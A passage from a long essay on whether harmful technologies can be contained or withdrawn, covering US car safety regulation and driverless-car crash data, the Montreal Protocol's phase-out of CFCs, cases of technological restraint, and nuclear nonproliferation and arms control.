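Haddon's list of ten general strategies against hazards bears even more directly on the question of inevitability. The first strategy is to prevent the hazard from being created. The other nine apply to hazards that exist, and include reducing the amount of the hazard, separating people from it in time or space, putting a barrier between them, and repairing the damage. Someone who cannot prevent a technology has therefore lost one of the ten options, though it may be the best one. Haddon warned that his list was an aid to thinking and could not determine which policy to choose. He also pointed out that people can often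 reduce a harm without knowing exactly what causes it, as when a town purifies its water without identifying every germ. This makes Collingridge's dilemma a little less severe.

### The 1966 law and the loop it began

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought the case against car design to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). His best-known target was the Chevrolet Corvair, which he said tended to go out of control. Federal tests published in 1972 found that it handled about as well as similar cars, so this example was weaker than his general argument. General Motors helped his cause by hiring private detectives to investigate him, for which its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966.

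In September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The act let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars and required manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects. A 1974 amendment made manufacturers repair the defects free of charge. The law gave regulators a way to keep correcting cars as they learned more, so nobody had to foresee every danger.

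Seat belts show how long a correction can take. Federal rules required them in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore one. New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear them in 1984, other states followed, and today about nine in ten front-seat occupants do. US regulators estimate that a lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%. This counts against Haddon's preference for passive measures, because one of the most effective safety devices in a car protects only people who choose to use it, and it needed police enforcement to work.

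Airbags were introduced to reduce road deaths, but their design also had to be corrected. Haddon complained in 1980 that carmakers had been fighting rules on automatic protection for more than twelve years. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. Early airbags inflated hard enough to stop an unbelted man, and some killed children and short drivers who sat close to them. By 2008 regulators had counted more than 290 such deaths in low-speed crashes, most of them in cars built before 1998. Investigators had worked out the cause from crash records, and regulators then allowed weaker airbags and later required systems that adjust to the person in the seat. Perrow's warning that a safety device is one more part that can go wrong was correct here, but these changes largely fixed the fault.

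Finding and fixing the causes of road deaths depends on records. Since 1975 the US federal government has taken an annual census of crash deaths, which includes details of the crash, vehicle, road and driver. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) uses the census to show that deaths per person fell by 44% between 1975 and 2024. Fixes also depend on owners responding to recalls. When airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata began to burst and spray metal fragments, manufacturers recalled about 67 million of them in the United States, but years later many drivers had still not brought their cars in for repair.

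### Peltzman's objection

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that requiring safety devices in cars had not reduced deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman replied that drivers who feel safer may drive faster or pay less attention, offsetting the extra protection. He used data from before regulation to estimate how many deaths to expect afterwards, and found that the actual number was about the same. In his time-series data, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal crashes.

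The long record gives Peltzman some support. Deaths per mile fell by about 3.1% a year from 1923 to 1966, before the law, and by about 2.7% a year from 1966 to 2025. Better roads, better hospitals and more experienced drivers had been reducing the rate for decades, so nobody can tell from the trend alone what the law added. But the rate rose by 12% between 1961 and 1966, just before the law. Peltzman was also writing early, when many cars on the road were older than the standards and most people didn't wear seat belts.

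Later studies mostly find that drivers compensate much less than he thought. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared US states as they introduced belt laws. If belts made people reckless, deaths among those outside the car should have risen with belt use. They found no significant sign of this, and total deaths fell, although by considerably less than the government's estimates implied. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) did find strong evidence that professional stock-car racers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. But racers have much more to gain from an extra risk than most commuters, who would save only a minute or two.

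Peltzman's objection also applies to the best-known estimate of the law's benefits. Sleet and colleagues report that federal vehicle standards saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. The underlying government study also counts devices that carmakers adopted voluntarily. It bases its estimate on how well each device protects people, so it could miss any extra crashes that the devices encouraged. The true number is probably lower, though the seat-belt evidence makes it very unlikely to be zero.

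Even without reckless drivers, safety improvements can benefit some road users and not others. Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026) reports that cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high in 2025 while total deaths fell. Airbags and crumple zones do little for a cyclist. Short's complaint about trial and error, that the people who suffer from an error are often not the ones who made it, also applies to safety improvements.

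### Sweden, the United States and Kenya

Countries with the same cars have very different road death rates. The World Health Organization's *Global Status Report on Road Safety 2018* uses a common method to estimate that, in 2016, there were 2.8 road deaths per 100,000 people in Sweden, 12.4 in the United States and 27.8 in Kenya.

Sweden's parliament adopted a policy called Vision Zero in 1997. Its long-term goal is that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. It also moved the final responsibility for safety from road users to the people who design and run the system. Drivers must still obey the rules, but if they break them and people get hurt, the designers have to change something. Claes Tingvall, one of the policy's architects, and Narelle Haworth (1999) derived maximum speeds from what a human body can survive. They suggested at most 30 km/h where cars may hit pedestrians,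 50 where they may hit each other side-on, and 70 where they may collide head-on. A road authority that wants higher speeds must first prevent that kind of collision. Sweden did so on many country roads by running a steel cable down the middle, and its evaluations found that deaths on those roads fell by roughly three quarters.

The national figures are less clear, and the evidence for Vision Zero itself is much weaker than the evidence for the cable barriers. Swedish road deaths fell from 1,307 in 1970 to 541 in 1997, when Vision Zero began, and to 221 in 2019. That is a fall of about 59% in each period, the first lasting 27 years and the second 22, so the decline became somewhat faster under Vision Zero but had begun long before it. Sweden also missed its first target badly, with 471 deaths in 2007 against a goal of 270.

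Part of the gap in road deaths between Sweden and the United States exists because Americans drive more. In 2016 Sweden had about 3.3 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres and the United States about 7.3, so the US rate was a little over twice Sweden's per kilometre, compared with more than four times per person. Wealth can't explain the remaining gap, since Americans are on average richer than Swedes. Road design, speed, drink-driving, belt use and vehicle size all differ, and comparing two countries can't show how much each contributes. Driving less is also a way to reduce deaths, but rates per kilometre don't capture its effect.

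Kenya is harder to compare. The WHO's estimate of deaths is more than four times the number Kenyan authorities recorded, and good figures for distance driven are scarce. Kenyans have far fewer vehicles per head than Swedes or Americans, and many of those killed were pedestrians. Poverty affects the roads, the hospitals and the age of the vehicles all at once. The comparison rules out a fixed amount of harm per car, but it does not show that Kenya could reach Sweden's death rate by copying Swedish rules without Sweden's spending on roads and emergency care.

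Vision Zero also shows that whether a harm counts as solved depends on what a society accepts. Sweden has one of the lowest road death rates in the world and officially regards it as too high, while the United States tolerates a rate several times as high.

### Driverless cars

The newest attempt to reduce road deaths is to replace the driver. Waymo runs taxis in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly.

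Kusano and his co-authors work with Waymo, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Rise of the machines*, which covers 2021 to 2024. At the time, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the government, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore read the company reports and kept only crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, although about half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside to injure. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but about 3% more in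 Austin, where the sample was small.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with driver assistance.

These differences are large, but they are not yet strong evidence about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the period, but human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles on those roads, so zero would not be surprising even if the cars were no safer. They found three cyclist crashes, too few to show a difference in either direction. Waymo itself, using more miles, reports 86% fewer cyclist crashes with injuries. Its cars had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, and the effect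 on deaths should become clearer as that total grows.

The results also apply to only one company. No other operator publishes enough mileage data to calculate its crash rate, and federal rules do not require it. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise soon stopped its driverless service. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its miles by month and place, because reading crash reports by hand will soon be impractical. The institute's president, David Harkey, said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. A driverless fleet could make the loop much faster than it was for seat belts. A company can correct all its cars with one software update, much as AI developers correct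 models after release, but a bad update could also reach every car at once.

Airlines already have the kind of reporting that driverless cars lack. International rules call for investigations of serious accidents to prevent the next one, not to assign blame, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a factor of about 39. Over the same period, US road deaths per mile fell by a factor of just over three. In 2024 the International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, with 244 deaths on board. Yearly totals vary widely, and one Air India crash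 in June 2025 killed 241 people on the plane. Shared reports probably don't explain the whole decline, because jet engines, navigation and training improved too. Aviation is also easier to supervise than road traffic, because it involves a few thousand companies and their professional pilots instead of hundreds of millions of private drivers.

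## Withdrawing the gases that damaged the ozone layer

Cars became safer while people went on driving them, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were withdrawn. These gases were once used in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world, and their production had almost ended by 2010. They are the clearest counterexample to the idea that nobody can withdraw a technology once the world depends on it, though several things made them easier to give up than most technologies.

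### What CFCs did

A refrigerator lets a liquid evaporate inside the cabinet, which absorbs heat, and then compresses the vapour back into a liquid outside, which releases the heat. Early models used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found that CFCs could do the same job without catching fire or poisoning people. Manufacturers later used CFCs to push deodorant and hairspray out of cans, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean circuit boards.

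CFCs were safe to handle because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that the gases drift into the stratosphere, the layer between roughly 10 and 50 kilometres up, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Most of the atmosphere's ozone is in the same layer. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, and it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

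Molina and Rowland described two reactions that follow each other:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then loses that oxygen to a free oxygen atom and can start again. If the chlorine has a chance p of leaving the cycle for good in each round, it destroys 1/p ozone molecules on average. Chemists often put this number at about 100,000 (so p is about one in 100,000), which is why a small amount of gas can do a great deal of damage.

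Ozone destruction over Antarctica happens mostly in a few weeks of spring. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaty, explains that a ring of strong winds traps very cold air there in winter, and clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn inactive chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns, large amounts of active chlorine appear at once.

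### From a prediction to a treaty

In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, although nobody had yet observed the ozone loss that Molina and Rowland had predicted. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps, but most countries did not. The case for further restrictions then seemed to weaken, as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Meanwhile, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics offset most of the decline in spray cans. This was a severe form of Collingridge's dilemma, since the world was becoming more dependent on CFCs while the estimates of harm were shrinking.

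The estimates had left out the reactions on Antarctic clouds. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to under 200. At ground-level pressure, 100 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick (NOAA 2026), so the layer had shrunk from about three millimetres to less than two.

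On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft were flying into the ozone hole that month. Their measurements, which tied the ozone loss firmly to chlorine, came out two weeks after the signing.

Von Neumann had expected people to accept such restraint only after a disaster. He was partly right, because damage that scientists could measure gave the negotiations much of their urgency. But the damage was over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives, and governments acted before it had caused a disaster for people elsewhere.

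### What industry said about replacements

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop if reputable evidence showed that the gases endangered health. It also looked for substitutes but had largely given up by about 1980, when the prospect of new regulation was fading. After the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a cap on production that year, makers and users of CFCs formed a lobby group to oppose it. They argued that the science was uncertain, that many uses had no adequate substitute and that a cap would be expensive.

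In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Its chemists had identified some of the likely compounds in the 1970s. Claims that there was no substitute had mostly meant that none could compete, because these compounds would cost several times as much to make as CFCs and few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal and cheap.

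The ozone hole had made some regulation likely, and American producers preferred an international agreement to a national law that would not bind their European competitors. In September 1986 their lobby group endorsed international limits on growth. DuPont opposed a complete phase-out until March 1988, when a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere as well. The company then announced that it would stop making CFCs.

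DuPont probably had a commercial motive as well as a moral one, since a producer with good substitutes could profit from a ban on the old product. That commercial motive helps to explain why the treaty worked. Once it was in place, the companies best able to obstruct it had a reason to want other countries to comply.

### Trade limits, money and a schedule that could tighten

The treaty's members used trade to make staying outside unattractive. From 1990 they stopped importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. Over the next few years they also stopped exporting CFCs to those countries and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. These limits would hardly have mattered with few members, but as more countries joined, any country that stayed out lost more of its suppliers and customers. The trade limits thus did part of the job that Varian gave to a court.

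Poorer countries needed a different incentive. They had used few CFCs and could fairly object to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. The 1987 text gave them ten more years to comply, but China and India stayed out. In 1990 members created a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of changing over, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members still contribute to the fund, and in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Of that, $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years.

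Members could also tighten the schedule as they learned more. For gases already on the list, a two-thirds majority can set earlier deadlines that bind every member without further ratification. In 1990 members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that deadline up to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Far fewer countries would probably have signed a treaty that demanded a complete ban in 1987, and substitutes were arriving by the time members voted for a ban. The negotiators had agreed on a weak limit that was easy to strengthen, which made their decision corrigible in Collingridge's sense.

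Ozone loss also depends on the world's total emissions, so a treaty to limit it could succeed even if some countries cheated. In the earlier example of twenty countries, each 95% likely to keep its promise, a weapons ban that needed all of them to comply would probably fail. But if each country makes a twentieth of the world's CFCs, and those that break the promise keep producing as much as before, production still falls by 95% on average.

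### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly. CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were the two most widely used CFCs, have average lifetimes in the atmosphere of about 52 and 102 years. If all emissions stopped today, about 38% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 now in the air would still be there in fifty years.

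The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 UN assessment, which found that if current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have already fallen about a third of the way from their 2000 peak to their level before the hole appeared. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

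A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992 (WMO 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA attributes its size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 level.

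The more useful comparison is with a world that never gave up CFCs. In 2009 Newman and his colleagues simulated a world where CFC production grew by 3% a year, and it lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The growth rate is an assumption, and people would probably have responded to the damage long before then. But the simulation shows how much harm CFCs could have done, even though people first welcomed them for their safety.

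Members also had to correct their solution, because some of the gases that replaced CFCs, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members extended the treaty to HFCs through the Kigali Amendment. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

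Another remaining gap is that the treaty does not limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials (feedstocks) for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators expected only 0.5% of this material to escape and expected its production to decline. Emissions have been much larger than they expected. The researchers project that these emissions will delay the ozone layer's full recovery by about seven years, according to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay at up to a decade, including the effects of space debris.

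### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

By the 2010s the ban on making CFCs for ordinary uses applied everywhere, and countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but those leaks should have been slowly declining. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions since 2012 had instead been about 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%, higher than in the previous decade. The most likely explanation was that somebody was making the gas again.

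Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, soon found Chinese factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the global increase, and possibly more, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. Two papers in 2021 reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, which brought them close to their earlier level. If the illegal production had continued for decades, it could have considerably delayed the ozone layer's recovery.

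The correction worked, but it took some luck. Members report their own production and the treaty has no inspectors, so the official figures showed nothing wrong. Scientists found the problem, after about six years, because they were still measuring a gas that the world had supposedly stopped making. They could locate the source of part of the increase only because stations were downwind of it. They could not say with confidence where the rest came from, since large parts of the world had no suitable station nearby.

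Those gaps remain. At their November 2026 meeting, members discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They also discussed HFC-23, a greenhouse gas whose measured emissions do not match what countries report. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. A ban spares regulators from having to make each product safer, as they did with cars, but somebody still has to check that the ban is holding. The ban's success may make monitoring harder to fund, because governments see less reason to watch a problem that seems to be over.

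### Other technologies that people turned down

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future effects of AI, has looked for other cases where people held back from a technology despite a large incentive to pursue it. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three in detail. Geoengineering here mainly means spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to learn quickly whether a vaccine works. The estimates in the table come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

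| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents and local opposition grew into national movements |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards had little to gain from approving risky research |

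AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can be very powerful when enforceable rules support them, and that scientists have unusual influence while a field is young. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. It also concludes that regulators often refuse valuable things because the public blames them for approving something harmful but gives them little credit for approving something useful. It adds that limiting use can also slow development. Nuclear plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them, but from about 1970 regulation and public opposition reduced the number built, so companies had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

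The estimates of forgone value are rough, and they measure benefits to society, most of which no company or government could have collected. An earlier vaccine, for example, would have earned a drug company only a small part of its value to the world. The group regards this as the biggest reason to doubt its conclusion, because it is unclear whether the temptation was nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion. The group is also not surprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering yet, because the costs of warming are not yet very high and the particles would act within months or years.

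None of the three cases closely matches CFCs. Geoengineering was never used, challenge trials were rare but not forbidden, and France kept building nuclear plants while Italy gave them up. AI Impacts lists CFCs only as a plausible case that it has not investigated.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has collected a much larger set of about 160 candidate cases of restraint. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, and Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. They also include radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned even though an attempt to agree a treaty against them had failed.

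Many of the cases don't involve refusal. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous, and long-range missiles made them less necessary. Communications satellites did the job of the copper needles better. Maas also includes the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving. It appeared in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had been holding it back. Cases where people dropped a technology because it didn't work or wasn't worth the money are weak evidence that people can resist one that is useful and profitable.

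Maas replies that people are too quick to explain restraint in this way. Once a state abandons a project, later observers tend to assume that it was never viable, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Unbuilt technologies also leave fewer records, so the true number of refusals may be much higher than any list suggests. Both points are reasonable, and the second is hard to dispute. But we can't tell from missing records what the missing cases were like, and many may simply have been bad ideas. The list also omits the number of comparable technologies that people did build, which we would need to work out how often people refuse. Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions has the same limitation.

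Restraint can also end. Biologists who paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 resumed them after agreeing on safety rules. British researchers began the first COVID-19 challenge trial in 2021, and in 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law requiring the country to give up nuclear power. Even the CFC ban depends on companies still obeying it, since anyone with a suitable chemical plant can make the gas. A delay may still be worth having, but it doesn't prove that a technology will stay unused.

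The most serious reason to think CFCs unusual is that people could give up the gases and still have cold food and hairspray. A few large companies made most of the supply, and they could sell the replacements. The US government also estimated in 1987 that the benefits to Americans of cutting their use, mostly from avoiding deaths from skin cancer, would be well over a hundred times the costs. Barnett and colleagues could therefore treat CFCs as an exception, as they do nuclear power.

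But the substitutes were partly a result of the decision to restrict CFCs. DuPont had stopped looking for them when regulation seemed unlikely and resumed when it seemed likely, so anyone judging in 1984 by the products then on sale would have concluded that most uses of CFCs were permanent. A lack of substitutes today is therefore weak evidence that none will exist once governments create demand for them. Still, governments were unwilling to give up the most important uses while they waited. They allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the general ban, until manufacturers had inhalers that worked without them.

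## Living with nuclear weapons

Governments withdrew CFCs, but they have kept nuclear weapons. Nine countries had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the yearly survey by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace institute. Nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. The harm of nuclear war has therefore been contained but not solved, and crews could still launch some of the weapons within minutes.

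### Whether people could forget how to build the bomb

The usual objection to complete disarmament is that nobody can uninvent the bomb. A group of American defence scholars quoted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* compared its discovery to that of fire and wrote that it "cannot be undone". MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this is only partly true. Textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but weapon designers also depend on tacit knowledge, skill that nobody can fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If designers stop working and train no successors, that knowledge will be lost when they die.

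Much of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. By early 1943 physicists knew in principle how an atomic bomb would work, and some expected the rest to be easy. The original plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. They had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, and how to set them off at every point almost simultaneously. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for one of their two bomb designs, so they had to abandon that design.

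Copying the bomb was hard too. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet designers set out to reproduce it with Stalin's full support. As MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Some of that time was spent producing plutonium in a country ruined by the war, so a lack of skill explains only part of the delay.

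The United States later lost a skill of this kind by accident. When it refurbished an old warhead in the 2000s, it could not at first remake a secret material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who had made the material were gone.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a design in about three years, and experts judged that it would work. However, they never had to build it, and experienced designers told them how their imagined experiments would have turned out. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accepted that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

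Even if they are right, uninvention would only delay a return to nuclear weapons. The first bomb took a few years of enormous effort, and anyone starting again would know that it could work. A delay of a few years could still be valuable, because other countries might notice the attempt and respond. But MacKenzie suggests that the skill might disappear only after a pause of two generations, and no nuclear state has begun one. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that losing the skill is only one part of lasting disarmament, which would also mean taking apart the materials and institutions that sustain the weapons and changing what people think the weapons are for.

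### The countries that stopped

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so this was a warning about what might happen if diplomacy failed. There were at most seven nuclear-armed countries in 1975, according to the dates in Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*, and there are nine now. The 1975 count includes Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons.

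Many more countries have considered nuclear weapons than have acquired them. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 that at least explored a weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one (another summary of the paper gives 16), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six warheads. The other 21, about two thirds, never got the bomb. *Paths Untaken* (Maas 2022), published on Verfassungsblog, uses a looser count and finds that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes they began or considered. These counts are better evidence of restraint than a general list of unbuilt technologies, because they include the countries that went ahead.

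The countries that stopped did so for very different reasons, and some of the 31 had barely begun. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in return for economic help and security assurances.

Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes much of the limited spread of nuclear weapons to alliances. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that had no nuclear weapons of their own, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. For these countries, an ally's protection was a substitute for nuclear weapons, as the new refrigerants were for CFCs. That protection now looks less secure. SIPRI reports that Germany and several other European countries want to supplement American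 protection with French and British weapons.

### How the treaty and its inspections work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. APS's *Can Nuclear Proliferation be Stopped?* describes it as a bargain between countries that had tested nuclear weapons and those that had not. The countries without weapons promise not to acquire any, and they accept inspections. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The five recognised nuclear states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* describes this promise as a legal duty to disarm fully. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

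The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, which resemble a financial audit. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and put seals and cameras on stores to detect whether anyone has opened them between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb (8 kg for plutonium), before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

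Inspectors who audit only the nuclear material a government declares cannot find a secret factory. Iraq was considered a compliant member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when inspectors discovered, after the 1991 Gulf War, that it had been running a large hidden programme. The IAEA then wrote the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites, but each government decides whether to sign it.

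Like the ozone treaty, the NPT was weak at first and became stronger after countries had signed it. Bunk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, since France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed outside it. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten more countries had the means and the motive to follow, but only three did. In the meantime, exporting countries had agreed on a list of equipment that they would sell only under inspection, and the IAEA had hired more specialists.

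Countries can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspections can also fail when countries go to war. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched most of the way to weapons grade.

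### Locks, hotlines, test limits and smaller arsenals

The countries that kept the bomb also have continuing safety measures. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American weapons stationed in Europe, so that nobody could arm one without a code from higher up. These locks protect against thieves and rogue officers, but only if people use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that into the 1970s the code for American long-range missiles was eight zeros. The US Air Force has denied this. Even when used properly, the locks don't stop a leader who has the code from ordering an attack by mistake.

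Hotlines are meant to prevent that kind of mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct teletype line the next year and used it during the 1967 war in the Middle East. In May 2025, after four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, senior officers of the two armies arranged a ceasefire by telephone. A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and SIPRI finds that some nuclear states now have little direct communication with one another.

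The first treaty limiting nuclear tests, in 1963, banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It ended most of the radioactive fallout from tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Most governments have behaved as if it were in force, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea openly tested. Designers also gradually lose tacit skill when they do not test. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a prediction within 25% of a bomb's actual yield was "pretty good", and that they needed real explosions to correct their computer models.

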